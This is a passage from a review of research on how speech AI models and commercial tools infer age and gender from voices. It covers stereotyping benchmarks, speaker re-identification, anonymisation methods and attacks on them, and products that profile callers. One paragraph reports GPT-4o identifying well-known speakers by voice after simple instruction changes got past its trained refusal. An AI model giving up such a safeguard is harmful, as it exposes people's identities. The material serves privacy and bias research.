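| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 16.8% | 14.9% | 25.8% | 22.6% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87.6% | 90.1% | 22.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

The largest gap was 11.8 points, for the smaller Qwen model, so about 20 of the 170 patients would get different advice if they sounded old. Step-by-step reasoning reversed the direction of that gap. The number of models with a statistically significant age gap rose from four to five, and the average gap stayed close to four points.

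The results for gender were different. With direct answers, half of the models treated men's and women's voices differently, and DeSTA2.5 recommended surgery eight to ten points more often for men than for women. With step-by-step reasoning, no gap exceeded two points and none was significant. Tam and Chen suggest that models process age and gender in different ways. A simpler possibility is that, when reasoning about the case, the models treated age as medically relevant and gender as mostly irrelevant.

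Age affects the risks of surgery, so more caution with older patients can be reasonable. But a clinic already has the patient's date of birth, which is more reliable than guessing age from the voice. The five models that named an age group were right only 57% to 66% of the time.

The recordings in old voices were also longer, averaging 42 seconds instead of 34, and less clear. Transcription software got 8.9% of their words wrong, compared with 6.1% for young voices. Some of the age gap may therefore come from misheard symptoms.

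All of these gaps are small next to how much the models' answers varied with the form of the input. The smaller Qwen model recommended surgery for 97.6% of the patients when given the original text, 75.3% when given audio and 14.8% when given an automatic transcript of the recording. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 26.5% with text to 5.3% with audio. Models this erratic aren't fit to give surgical advice to anyone. The experiment is better evidence that a voice can change a decision than of how large the effect would be in a competent medical system.

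### Does the voice add bias or release it?

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* seems to contradict Holtermann and colleagues. It concludes that most of the stereotyping in speech models comes from the text model inside them, and that speech often reduces it.

The BASIS-Bench benchmark separates stereotyping from requested personalisation, in which the instructions tell the model to adapt its answer to the speaker. In the stereotyping test, the model receives the spoken start of a story and picks the more suitable continuation. For example, the speaker might say "I walked into my kitchen", and the model would choose between a continuation about cooking dinner and one about drinking a beer.

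The researchers started with Spoken StereoSet, an existing set of such stories, and discarded about half of the gender items and over a third of the age items. In one discarded item, an 80-year-old woman either sorts old love letters or teaches her grandchildren poker, so a stereotyped choice could reflect a stereotype about age or gender.

Each of eight models answered in four conditions. It received either the recording or a transcript, with or without a written sentence stating the speaker's gender or age group. The published results are shares of stereotyped choices. Putting them into Holtermann and colleagues' formula gives these log odds ratios for gender:

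| What the model received | Average of eight models | Qwen3-Omni | MOSS-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Recording | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Recording and stated gender | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Transcript and stated gender | 0.70 | 1.24 | 0.50 |

The transcript alone has about zero effect because it contains no information about gender. Adding the voice increases the effect a little on average and a good deal in MOSS-Audio. Stating the gender in writing increases it far more. The stereotypes are therefore mostly in the text model, and they affect the answer when the input indicates the speaker's group.

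The two sets of results seem to differ mainly because the comparisons differ. Holtermann and colleagues compared the voice with a first name, which is a fairly weak hint about gender, while BASIS-Bench compared it with an explicit statement of gender. A voice can influence a model's answers more than "Mary says:" and less than "the speaker is female".

What the model is asked also matters. Holtermann and colleagues asked which term best described the speaker, which directs attention to the person, unlike a request to continue a story. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) repeated their test on Qwen3-Omni and got a log odds ratio of 0.24. The same model's ratio in the story test was 0.01.

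The choice of models explains some of the rest. BASIS-Bench covers only models whose weights anyone can download, so it can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would be biased in the story test. Voxtral, the only model in both studies, showed no significant bias from the voice in either. But its ratio in the story test rose to about 1.0 when it read the transcript with the speaker's gender. Voxtral took most men for women in these recordings, so its result with the voice probably reflects misjudged gender more than an absence of stereotypes. This supports Holtermann and colleagues' view that better recognition could bring more bias.

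The two studies also agree that switching from typing to speaking can expose a person to stereotypes the text model already had, even if the voice creates no new ones. A typed question without a name gives the model little sign of the user's gender, but users can't leave that information out when they ask the same question aloud.

In *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the speech encoder may be the cause. They asked six LLaMA-Omni models 1,151 questions in eight synthetic voices. On questions with one male-typed and one female-typed answer, the models mostly chose the male-typed one whatever the voice. The text models inside them leaned in different directions, but all six use the same speech encoder, Whisper.

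That evidence is weak because the models also went through training that joined Whisper to the text model, which could have shifted their preferences, and nobody replaced Whisper with another encoder to check. The preference also changed when Choi and colleagues added the option "Cannot be determined", with one model switching from strongly preferring male-typed answers to strongly preferring female-typed ones. Holtermann and colleagues' measure would score such a preference as zero, since it is the same for men and women.

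### When a model should use the voice

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* introduces 70 questions that are fairly safe for an adult to ask but dangerous for a child, such as how to mend a broken lamp, build a bonfire or get a ball off the roof, or how many sleeping pills to take. The paper argues that a model that hears a child should not give the step-by-step instructions it would give an adult.

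Current models often fail to distinguish between child and adult speakers. Researchers compared models' internal representations of the same question asked in a child's voice and in an adult's voice. In the middle layers, which process the question's meaning, the two representations became more alike. When the speaker first said "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old", the representations moved apart in those layers. The models could take age into account when the speaker stated it, but disregarded it when the voice was the only cue.

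Health advice can also depend on sex. BASIS-Bench includes a question about whether to take iron supplements as a precaution. Men seldom need them, while women who menstruate are more likely to be short of iron.

The scoring rules in *ParaS2S* (2025) go further and reward models for adapting without being asked. A model gets the top score if it suggests different swimwear to men and women, or uses fashionable slang with a young speaker. BASIS-Bench, by contrast, counts adaptation as appropriate only when the instructions ask for it, because guessing someone's preferences from their gender or age is a form of stereotyping.

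If a model tailors its answers to a speaker's apparent age or gender only on request, the rule works well for swimwear. A woman can ask for women's swimwear in two words, while a trans man who is offered it unasked has to correct the model. The rule works badly for sleeping pills, because a six-year-old won't ask for an answer suitable for children.

The harm a wrong guess could do is a better guide to when a model should use the voice. An adult mistaken for a child and told to ask a grown-up for help with the lamp loses a few seconds, but a child mistaken for an adult may get an electric shock. It therefore makes sense for a model to be more careful when a speaker sounds like a child, even if the guess is unreliable, as long as it doesn't treat an adult-sounding voice as proof of age. Using the voice to choose health advice makes less sense, because a voice gives no direct evidence of sex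 and the model can ask, or give both answers in two sentences.

The models also adapt poorly when told to. BASIS-Bench instructed them to answer general-knowledge questions formally for adults and playfully for children, judging by the voice. Children got the playful style 70% of the time on average, but adults got the formal one only 37% of the time. Qwen3-Omni could tell children from adults fairly well when asked, yet it gave about three in four adults the answer meant for children. On health questions where the correct answer depends on the speaker's gender, the models chose correctly for 83% of women's voices and 32% of men's. They mostly chose the woman's answer regardless of the speaker, as they did when given only a transcript.

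### Training the bias away

The obvious remedy is to train a model on the right answers to a bias test. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained some versions of three models to pick the answer that contradicts the stereotype, then tried them on new questions from the same test and on a different test.

On the same test, at least 99% of Qwen2-Audio's answers went against the stereotype after training, as intended. The effect was uneven on the other test. After training on the story questions, the model's share of counter-stereotyped answers to questions about occupations rose from 27% to 53% for male voices, but only from 23% to 25% for female voices. A LLaMA-Omni model trained to give neutral answers often rejected all the options, replying "None of the above" to more than 70% of the story questions.

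Long answers changed even less predictably with the speaker's voice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had the models give career advice, respond to a distressed worker, decide on a promotion and tell a bedtime story about the speaker. Even after training, some models recommended nursing to speakers with women's voices, and administrative or leadership jobs in healthcare to those with men's. A good score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat people equally in conversation.

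Al Ali and colleagues tried to remove information about the speaker's gender from the audio encoder's output. They trained a small classifier to recognise gender from that output. They then reversed the training signal that passed from the classifier back to the encoder, so the encoder learned to make gender harder to recognise. At the same time, they trained the model on ordinary audio tasks so that it wouldn't forget how to understand speech.

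This produced what they call a gender-unaware model. They then trained a copy of the original model to imitate the original on ordinary tasks and the gender-unaware model on questions that invite a stereotype, such as what the speaker is doing in a kindergarten. The aim was a model that can detect a speaker's gender but does not use it unless asked.

| Model | Gender recognised: original | Gender-unaware | Copy | Log odds ratio: original | Gender-unaware | Copy |
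|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 46% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100% | 55% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96% | 51% | 93% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The gender-unaware models were less biased, and their scores on a general test of audio understanding fell by less than four points or rose. Qwen3-Omni identified gender correctly 55% of the time by calling 95.5% of the voices female, so it still gave confident answers when it could no longer reliably detect gender. Nemotron declined to answer 37% of the time but was right about 81% of the other voices, so it had kept some of the information. Removing gender perception also made two of the models use the wrong pronoun more often.

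The copies were at best a partial success. Qwen2-Audio's bias fell by almost half, but Qwen3-Omni's fell only from 0.24 to 0.22, a change well within the range of chance for a test of this size. The researchers saved 80 versions of each copy during training and picked the least biased of those that still performed well. For Qwen3-Omni, 86% of the saved versions were more biased than the original model.

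Al Ali and colleagues blame the training data, which rewards short, confident answers and sometimes contains the stereotypes they wanted to remove. In one example, the answer labeled correct is that a speaker's female gender makes her tone nurturing and the message less authoritative. They estimate that a carefully written set of about 15,000 examples would do better.

Changing the recording before it reaches the model is simpler, but it reduces the model's performance more. When Al Ali and colleagues shifted every voice to a pitch of 144 Hz, the three models scored four to six points lower on the test of audio understanding. Qwen3-Omni still recognised the speaker's gender 66% of the time.

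## Experiments on re-identifying speakers and on hiding age and gender

Guessing that a caller is a man in his fifties shortens the list of people he could be, though it isn't enough to name him. Each further trait shortens the list again. If only one person fits all the traits, anyone who has another source that links those traits to names, such as a staff directory, can identify the caller.

### From four traits to one person

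Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested this in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, using YouTube interviews with 72 celebrities. They labelled each speaker with a gender, one of three age bands, one of six professions and one of 29 accents, using nationality as a proxy for accent.

Two genders and three age bands divide the 72 speakers into six groups, averaging 12 speakers each. Adding the accents and professions makes 2 × 3 × 29 × 6, or 1,044, possible profiles, more than 14 per speaker. Based on their true traits, 28 speakers (38.9%) had a profile that nobody else shared. Another 12 shared theirs with one other person, and 20 had a profile that at least ten people shared.

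The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the four traits from speaker embeddings. The baseline in the table is random guessing, with each option chosen as often as it occurs.

| Trait | Options | Baseline | From one recording | From all of a speaker's recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age | 3 | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent | 29 | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession | 6 | 42% | 53% | 60% |

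A program that always named the most common age band would have done at least as well as the age classifier. The baseline guesses each band in proportion to its share of the cases, so its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared shares. A baseline of 71% therefore implies that about 83% of the cases were in one band. The profession classifier may have learned to recognise settings, such as press conferences, as well as voices.

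When classifiers guessed the traits from all of a speaker's recordings, 23 speakers (31.9%) had a unique profile, compared with 28 when the true traits were used. But the number who shared a profile with fewer than four others rose from 47 to 49, so the classifiers' errors did not reliably protect people.

A unique profile helps an attacker only if it leads to the right person. To test whether it does, Rahman and colleagues compared the profile guessed from one recording with profiles guessed from many recordings of all 72 people, whose names the attacker knew. If several people matched, the attacker picked one of them at random. The attacker named the right person 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for picking at random from all 72.

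When the attacker had the 72 people's true traits instead of guessed ones, the success rate fell to 28%. The classifier's consistent mistakes explain the drop. If it always estimates a 38-year-old singer's age as 55, the wrong age links her recordings as well as the right one would.

Perfect guesses of the speakers' profiles would have identified 53% or 54% of the speakers on average. Picking at random among people who share a profile gets one person right on average, whatever the size of the group, so the expected number of correct identifications equals the number of different profiles. The published group sizes imply 38 or 39 profiles.

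These rates depend heavily on the sample. Celebrities have varied nationalities and public biographies, and a list of 72 is short. Rahman and colleagues consider it long enough, because earlier research identified individuals in large datasets from a few facts. But there are only 1,044 profiles, so at most about 1% of 100,000 bank customers could be unique. For a list that long, an attacker would need more detailed traits or other information.

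### Adding an address to an altered voice

Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, measured how much other information about a speaker helps an attacker identify a disguised voice. They used software to disguise the voices of 22,024 English-speaking donors to Common Voice, then gave each donor a fictional home in the English county of Rutland, based on census figures. The attacker looked for a rule, such as "sounds at least this similar and lives in this area", that fitted exactly one person.

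Some rules do this by luck. If a rule fits each of n people with probability w, the chance that it fits exactly one of them is

nw(1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

In a group of 365 people, the rule "born on 3 May" has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one person, even if whoever chose the rule knows nothing about anyone in the group. An attack is therefore evidence of a privacy leak only if it succeeds more often than that.

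The table shows the results for an attacker who had trained a speaker recogniser on disguised speech and had only one recording of each candidate.

| What the attacker used | Candidates left | By luck | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 12,800 | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Voice and large census area | 2,583 | 36.8% | 41.9% |
| Voice and smallest census area | 123 | 37.0% | 58.5% |
| Voice, smallest area and living alone | 24 | 37.8% | 71.8% |

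The disguised voice alone was almost useless for finding one person among 12,800 but helped a great deal among 24. The address mattered less when recordings were longer. With 30 recordings per person and 3,200 candidates, the voice alone was enough to single someone out 95% of the time.

Thiombiano and colleagues did not give the attacker anyone's age or gender, but they note that the same calculation applies to any fact that narrows the list. Knowing a speaker's gender and which of three equal age bands they belong to would cut 12,800 candidates to about 2,100, slightly fewer than the large census area left. By that comparison, the two traits would raise the attacker's success from 38% to roughly 42%. The gain could be smaller, because the voice comparison may already use any signs of age and gender that remain in the disguised voice.

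### How voice anonymisation works

Most anonymisation systems split speech into its content, its pitch curve and an embedding of the voice. They replace the embedding with that of another speaker, real or invented, and synthesise the speech again. Thiombiano and colleagues used a system that averages the embeddings of 100 people, drawn at random from the 200 in a collection who sound least like the speaker.

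Rahman and colleagues tested four other methods, which Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe in detail:

- Formant shifting moves the resonances towards a point near 2,500 Hz by a random amount. At one typical setting, a formant at 500 Hz moves to about 690 Hz and one at 3,500 Hz to about 3,280 Hz. The method doesn't change the pitch.
- Phonetic resynthesis writes down the speech sounds with their length, pitch and loudness. It multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by a random number between 0.6 and 1.4, and an artificial voice reads out the result.
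- Codec conversion turns speech into two sets of codes, one for what the person says and one for how it sounds. It keeps the first and generates the second in someone else's voice.
- Quantised conversion forces the content through a fixed set of number lists, too coarse to keep much detail about the speaker. It keeps the pitch curve and adds a new voice.

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research contest run since 2020, grades voice anonymisation systems on how well they hide a speaker's identity while keeping the words and, since 2024, the emotion. It does not directly reward hiding gender or age. In 2024 the organisers compared men's voices only with men's and women's only with women's, so a system could have earned a perfect privacy score without hiding speakers' gender.

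Even switching the gender of every voice wouldn't necessarily hide the speakers' gender, because an attacker who knows that a system always does this can reverse a gender classifier's output. In 2024, one team picked the new voice from speakers of the other gender in four of its six systems.

### What the classifiers still detect

Rahman and colleagues ran their classifiers on one recording per speaker after each method. The last column shows how often the attack, using guessed profiles for the 72 known people, identified the right person.

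| Recording | Gender | Age | Accent | Profession | Person named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 76% | 64% | 53% | 33% |
| Formant shifting | 80% | 56% | 52% | 57% | 22% |
| Phonetic resynthesis | 47% | 31% | 38% | 26% | 18% |
| Codec conversion | 67% | 65% | 38% | 38% | 29% |
| Quantised conversion | 53% | 36% | 49% | 39% | 18% |

Gender was easiest to guess after formant shifting, which makes sense because pitch separates most men from most women. After phonetic resynthesis and quantised conversion, guesses were right only about half the time, probably because the new voice could be of either sex. The 67% accuracy for codec conversion may mean little, since always guessing the more common gender would have scored about 66%.

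The attack still identified people 13 to 21 times as often as random guessing would. The paper also gives results for an attacker who has the known people's true traits, but two of those results can't be right as described. They imply that the attack identified 42% of speakers after quantised conversion and 38% after phonetic resynthesis. To match someone's true profile, all four guesses must be correct, and the classifiers got age right only 36% of the time in the first case and profession only 26% of the time in the second. Rahman and colleagues attribute low error rates on altered speech to mistakes that the two profiles share, but that can't explain these results because a true profile contains no mistakes. The same software presumably produced the last column of the table, so those figures need checking too.

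The classifiers had also been trained only on ordinary speech. A determined attacker would run many recordings through the same anonymiser, which is easy when the software is public, and train a new classifier on the output.

### The VoicePrivacy results

The challenge uses an attacker who retrains. The privacy score is the attacker's equal error rate, and at 50% the attacker is only guessing.

In 2024, 13 teams entered 36 systems. The system that hid identity best, from Johns Hopkins University, transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read the transcript. The equal error rate for re-identifying speakers was 49.5%, compared with 4.6% for unaltered speech. Transcription software got 3.75% of the words wrong, up from 1.85%, so the content was well preserved. Emotion was mostly lost. A classifier recognised it 30.6% of the time, down from 71%, and random guessing among the four emotions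 would score 25%.

For 2026 the organisers made the attacker much stronger by training it first on about 9,000 hours of converted speech and then on the output of the system under attack (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*). They also added comparisons between men and women, because an attacker doesn't know whether a system has changed the speaker's gender. In *Listen to the Features*, Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026) give the organisers' corrected scores for their own entry and for the four methods that the Radboud researchers tested.

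| System | Equal error rate | Words wrong | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 3.4% | 1.8% | 71% |
| Formant shifting | 3.7% | 9.1% | 54% |
| Phonetic resynthesis | 14.2% | 4.3% | 38% |
| Codec conversion | 11.1% | 5.9% | 43% |
| Quantised conversion | 17.1% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Schneider and colleagues' entry | 8.9% | 2.6% | 43% |

Formant shifting hid almost nothing from this attacker, although it garbled the most words. Quantised conversion had an equal error rate of about 34% in 2024 and about 17% in 2026. Because the method was the same, its users were never as well protected as the earlier score suggested. However, *LiveAnon* (2026), which presents a real-time system for altering speech, warns that scores from the two years are not directly comparable, and the new comparisons between men and women may account for part of the drop.

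Schneider and colleagues' entry preserved the words best but sounded robotic. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave it 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the original speech. That may not matter for transcription, but few people would want to use the voice for phone calls.

### Methods aimed at gender itself

Some researchers try to remove the trait and leave the rest of the voice alone. Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech*, present RASO, a system that makes voices sound neither male nor female. It scales each speaker's pitch to the same average, about 150 Hz at the start of training. A woman who averages 200 Hz has her pitch multiplied by 0.75 throughout, which keeps her intonation. The system also moves the first three formants towards the average for both sexes. During training, an existing classifier scores the output,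 and the system learns to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible.

The researchers tested RASO and two competing methods on 40 speakers, first with the existing classifier and then with a version they had retrained on altered speech. They measured error as the equal error rate for telling men from women.

| Method | Words wrong | Error, existing classifier | Error, retrained classifier |
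|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 1.8% | 7.2% | – |
| Codec conversion | 5.9% | 48.6% | 32.2% |
| Noé and colleagues | 2.5% | 36.9% | 16.4% |
| RASO | 2.5% | 55.4% | 47.3% |

Codec conversion seemed nearly perfect until the attacker retrained the classifier, which was then right about two-thirds of the time. The method by Noé and colleagues trains a system to suppress information about sex before reconstructing the speech. It lost few words but gave the least protection against a retrained classifier, which was right about 84% of the time.

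RASO's 55.4% error rate overstates its protection, because an attacker who reversed every answer would be wrong only 44.6% of the time. The test also used the same classifier that RASO had trained against, so that classifier was bound to do badly. The 47.3% after retraining is better evidence, but that attacker started from the same classifier too, and one with a different design might find traces that RASO never learned to remove. Qu and colleagues measured how well the words were preserved but not how natural the voices sounded. RASO also needs to know whether each speaker is male or female before it can alter the voice, so it doesn't suit speakers who are neither.

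*LiveAnon* uses a simpler approach, converting every speaker into the same target voice. This should also hide gender, because pitch and resonance should no longer differ much between men and women. Its tests cover identity, words and emotion, so it is unknown how much pronunciation and timing still reveal about the speaker's gender or age.

Other methods alter the embedding without producing a new recording, which suits a company that stores embeddings but not audio. Al Ali and colleagues did this with gender-unaware models, which they trained to defeat a gender classifier. The models identified the correct gender only about half the time and lost little of their general ability to understand audio. But the gender result comes from the models' own answers, and a new classifier trained directly on the altered embeddings might identify gender more accurately.

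The same kind of training can also make the words much harder to recognize. Schneider and colleagues added a penalty for leaving traces of the speaker's identity, which made up less than 3% of the total weight in training. The attacker's equal error rate rose only from 11.4% to 13.7%, while the word error rate rose from 2.6% to 62.5%. Information about the speaker and information about the words evidently overlap in these representations, at least in that system.

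The results of all these tests depend on how strong the attack is. *VoxGuard* (2025) describes a simple attack that compares embeddings of two anonymised recordings to judge whether the speakers share a gender or accent. It did little better than chance, so the researchers then trained classifiers for the task. The simple attack's poor performance alone would not have supported a claim of privacy.

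None of these methods targets age, and age may be harder to hide. Phonetic resynthesis keeps the length of every speech sound, and listeners use speaking speed to judge age. A method that hid those cues would also have to change the rhythm of the speech. The low age scores in the Radboud study don't show whether the cues remain, since the classifiers were poor at age even on unaltered recordings.

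### Sending only the words

If a phone transcribes speech and sends only the text, the company receiving it has no pitch, formants or rhythm to analyse, and retraining a classifier doesn't help. The synthetic voice in the Johns Hopkins system likewise kept only the words of the original. Transcription on the company's own servers doesn't give this protection, because the company already has the recording.

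The words themselves can still give something away, as when a speaker mentions a pension.

In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) apply the principle of least privilege to speech. This principle, from computer security, gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its job. Under it, a company should first ask whether a task requires the sound or only the text. Setting a timer needs only the words, whereas a pronunciation tutor has to hear the voice.

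Their evidence includes a test in which GPT-4o decided whether to promote someone who said, "I consider myself a great construction worker." It recommended promotion for 65% of 20 male voices and 35% of 23 female ones. For a make-up salesperson, the figures were 45% and 26%. With so few voices, the second gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found little or no bias in some other versions of the test. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap, though, because a model that received the same transcript for all 43 voices couldn't have treated them differently.

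Telling the model not to use the voice is a weaker safeguard. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers, but after simple changes to its instructions, it refused at most 16% of the time for any of 12 well-known people. When it answered, it recognised Donald Trump every time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time. The researchers had removed clips that GPT-4o could identify from the transcript, so it must have recognised the speakers by their voices.

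The main objection is that a transcript loses meaning. "I'm fine" reads the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears, and a transcript doesn't show that a second person is whispering the answers. He and colleagues accept that models with direct access to sound can do more, and ask companies to weigh that benefit against the risks for each use.

A second objection is that transcription doesn't work equally well for everyone, so people whose speech is hard to transcribe would be the first to suffer if a service accepted only text. In Tam and Chen's medical experiment, transcription software made more mistakes with old voices than with young ones. In the 2026 challenge, a baseline that transcribed speech and read it out again raised the share of wrong words from 5.9% to 31.3% in German and from 4.1% to 16.3% in Spanish, though some of those errors came from the synthetic voice.

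Children could also lose protection. In the tests by Stewart and colleagues, Gemini mistook children for over-13s far more often when it had only a transcript of classroom talk. As a compromise, the phone could run a small classifier and send the transcript with one added label, such as "probably a child". The company would then have the information it needs for safety, but no recording that it could search for accent, health or identity. The label would still be a guess, though, and an adult with a high voice might never find out why the service had started treating her as a child.

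## Products that profile callers and users, and what speakers think of them

Companies have wanted to sort callers by voice for more than twenty years. A 2002 patent application, *Method and apparatus for improved call handling and service*, describes software that estimates a caller's age and gender and uses them to choose an advertisement or a suitable agent. The application shows only that someone had the idea, but evidence that a company sorted its customers this way is much rarer, and most of it comes from firms that sell the software.

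### Call centres

In November 2007 Siemens announced that it was developing software to assign agents based on the caller's age and gender, according to Engadget's *Siemens developing call center voice-recognition software that determines age and gender*. Siemens engineers had just co-written Metze and colleagues' paper on the telephone contest. It is unclear whether Siemens ever sold the software.

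Another team from the contest built a prototype call centre that adapted to the caller's age, gender and emotional state. Metze, Englert and colleagues argue in *Getting closer* that this helps people who call too rarely to have set any preferences. Companies also have a sales motive for profiling callers. The South China Morning Post reported that some banks had found middle-aged men more likely to buy a financial product from a younger woman. Those banks could have taken age and gender from their records, so the report isn't evidence of voice profiling, but it shows how guessing an unknown caller's age and gender could increase sales.

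In 2015, Llimona, Luque and colleagues at the telecom company Telefónica ran a voice-based gender classifier on 26,881 calls to a large company in Latin America (*Effect of gender and call duration on customer satisfaction*). The company's database had no gender for about 65% of the calls, and where it had one, the classifier's result differed from it 18% of the time. The researchers attributed most of these mismatches to people calling for someone else in their household. In 50 calls that four people checked by ear, the classifier was right 99% of the time and the database 81%. This is a good argument for using the voice, since a customer record describes the account holder, who may not be the caller.

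The company also asked customers to rate the service from 1 to 5. Llimona and colleagues conclude that customers were more satisfied when the agent was the same gender, and recommend that call centres detect gender during the call. Their counts don't support that conclusion. The table shows the share of customers who gave a 4 or a 5.

| Caller | Female agent | Male agent |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 77.6% | 77.2% |
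| Men | 76.1% | 75.0% |

76.1% of callers with an agent of the same gender were satisfied, compared with 76.4% of the others. The researchers found a statistically significant difference among the four pairings of caller and agent gender, but it seems to come mainly from women being slightly more satisfied than men. If anything, sending men to male agents would have lowered satisfaction by a percentage point.

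### Callers over 65

The best-documented use of age detection began at Telefónica in 2020. Early in the pandemic, the company gave priority to callers over 65, and some younger people lied about their age to skip the queue. Telefónica asked Nuance, an American speech technology company, whether software could identify the older callers.

Nuance already had software that told children from adults, so that its clients could apply the stricter privacy rules that many countries set for children. In *Nuance AI enables Telefónica to prioritize customer service for seniors*, Beranek (2020) explains that his team retrained this software on two sets of voices, one from people under 65 and one from people 65 or older. Nuance had previously trained its speaker recognition to ignore the effects of ageing, but this task required detecting them.

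Nuance's software for Telefónica moved callers who sounded old enough to the front of the queue and left the rest in the standard queue, even if they said they were over 65. In *Telefónica uses voice biometrics to personalize CX for seniors* (2022), Nuance claims that the software had processed more than 25 million calls, classified 16% of them as coming from seniors, and needed less than three seconds for each. It also claims 95% accuracy and a 60% drop in calls from younger people reaching agents. According to TechTarget's *Voice biometrics for CX detects customer age, fraud*, however, Beranek had conceded "double digit" inaccuracy for customers between 60 and 65 in 2020.

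Nuance doesn't define its accuracy figure. If the software correctly classifies 95% of seniors and 95% of everyone else, about 12% of calls must come from seniors for it to classify 16% as senior. Of the 4 million calls it moved to the front of the queue, about 1.1 million (27%) would then be from younger people, and about 150,000 calls from seniors would have stayed in the standard queue.

The system harms seniors whom it mistakes for younger callers. A 70-year-old with a young voice who gives her true age is treated the same as a caller who lies, whereas Telefónica would have believed her under the old system. This mistake is likely, because both listeners and programs tend to underestimate older people's ages. But most seniors presumably got through faster at a time when many depended on the phone, and a 58-year-old moved ahead by mistake had no reason to complain.

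Biometric Update's *Nuance updates voice biometric authentication to detect senior callers for fraud protection* reported in 2020 that Nuance was rolling out the detection of senior callers to all its customers. HSBC and the Australian Taxation Office were among those using its voice technology at the time, but it is unclear which users, if any, turned on age detection.

Microsoft has since bought Nuance. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes a consultant who believes that the product, Gatekeeper, has not officially been on sale since July 2024, though companies still buy and use it. Microsoft planned to add voice biometrics to its own call-centre software in September 2026. Its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) describes the feature as a way to check a caller's identity, which is a different task from guessing age. It is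 unclear whether Telefónica still sorts its callers by voice.

### Emergency lines and intercepted calls

In 2026, the Czech company Phonexia sells software that estimates a speaker's age and gender from the voice. Its *Age Estimation Technology* turns as little as three seconds of speech into a whole number between 0 and 100, and its *Gender Identification Technology* gives a probability for each gender. Phonexia advertises these products to call centres, to emergency services that want to choose a script or team by the caller's age or gender, and to investigators who want to find, for example, children's voices in a large number of intercepted calls.

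These are Phonexia's claims about its product, and it advertises no error rate with them. It names the Czech and Croatian interior ministries among the organisations that trust it, but it also sells other voice software, so the list doesn't show that either ministry estimates age from voices.

The software saves investigators hours of listening, but nobody may ever hear a recording that it puts in the wrong group. Callers to emergency lines are difficult to classify because frightened people cry and scream, and listeners in the experiments by Lavan and colleagues were worse at recognising men who were crying. An operator given the wrong script can notice the mistake at once, but an automatic menu would carry on with it.

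*Profiling Hoax Callers* (Singh, Keshet and Hovy, 2016) describes software for estimating the age, height, weight, health and income of people who make hoax emergency calls, and for identifying their surroundings from sounds such as a boat engine. The team worked with the research and investigative branches of the US Coast Guard and studied real hoax calls. They say such calls cost American agencies over a billion dollars a year and sometimes lead to deaths.

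Singh and colleagues' software cuts speech into single sounds, because some reveal more than others. In their tests, the vowels in "bay", "bat" and "beat" were the best guides to height. The software then measures fine details, such as the delay between the burst of a "t" and the moment the vocal folds start to vibrate. The researchers argue that speakers can't control this delay even when they disguise their voices.

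Hoax calls are among the hardest recordings to profile. A call may consist of the single word "Mayday", shouted in pretended panic. One recording had no signal below 240 Hz, the range that contains the F0 of most men and women. Singh and colleagues present reliable profiling as an unsolved problem. A wrong profile could send investigators after the wrong people. It is unclear whether any agency uses the method today.

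### Age checks

Websites that have to keep children out can check visitors' ages by asking them to read a sentence aloud. The Swiss company Privately received the first certificate for this kind of check in 2023, from Britain's Age Check Certification Scheme. According to Biometric Update's *Privately first certified for voice biometrics for age estimation to UK regulations*, the assessors found that the software classified every 13- and 14-year-old as a minor and every 26- and 27-year-old as an adult.

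That test leaves out everyone from 15 to 25, the people an age check is most likely to misclassify. Even software with an average error of five years would sort the two tested groups correctly about 85% of the time with a cut-off at 20. A perfect score is better than that, but it doesn't show how often a 17-year-old would pass. The company's online demo also returned the visitor's estimated gender, which an age check doesn't need. Biometric Update's company profile, *Privately*, now describes a product that combines voice with images and, optionally, text.

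In 2026 the Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, also lists *Helix*, an age check for social media, dating and adult sites that uses only the voice. The visitor speaks for two seconds, software on the visitor's device estimates their age, and the website receives only a pass or a fail. If it works as advertised, this is much better for privacy than uploading an identity card. But two seconds is less than the three that Feng and colleagues considered the minimum for a reliable estimate, and the listing gives no error rate.

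Voice is still a minor method of checking age. The *Age Assurance Briefing Slides* (2026) from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, list four signals of age (records, identity documents, faces and behaviour), and voice is not among them.

### Labels that arrive with the transcript

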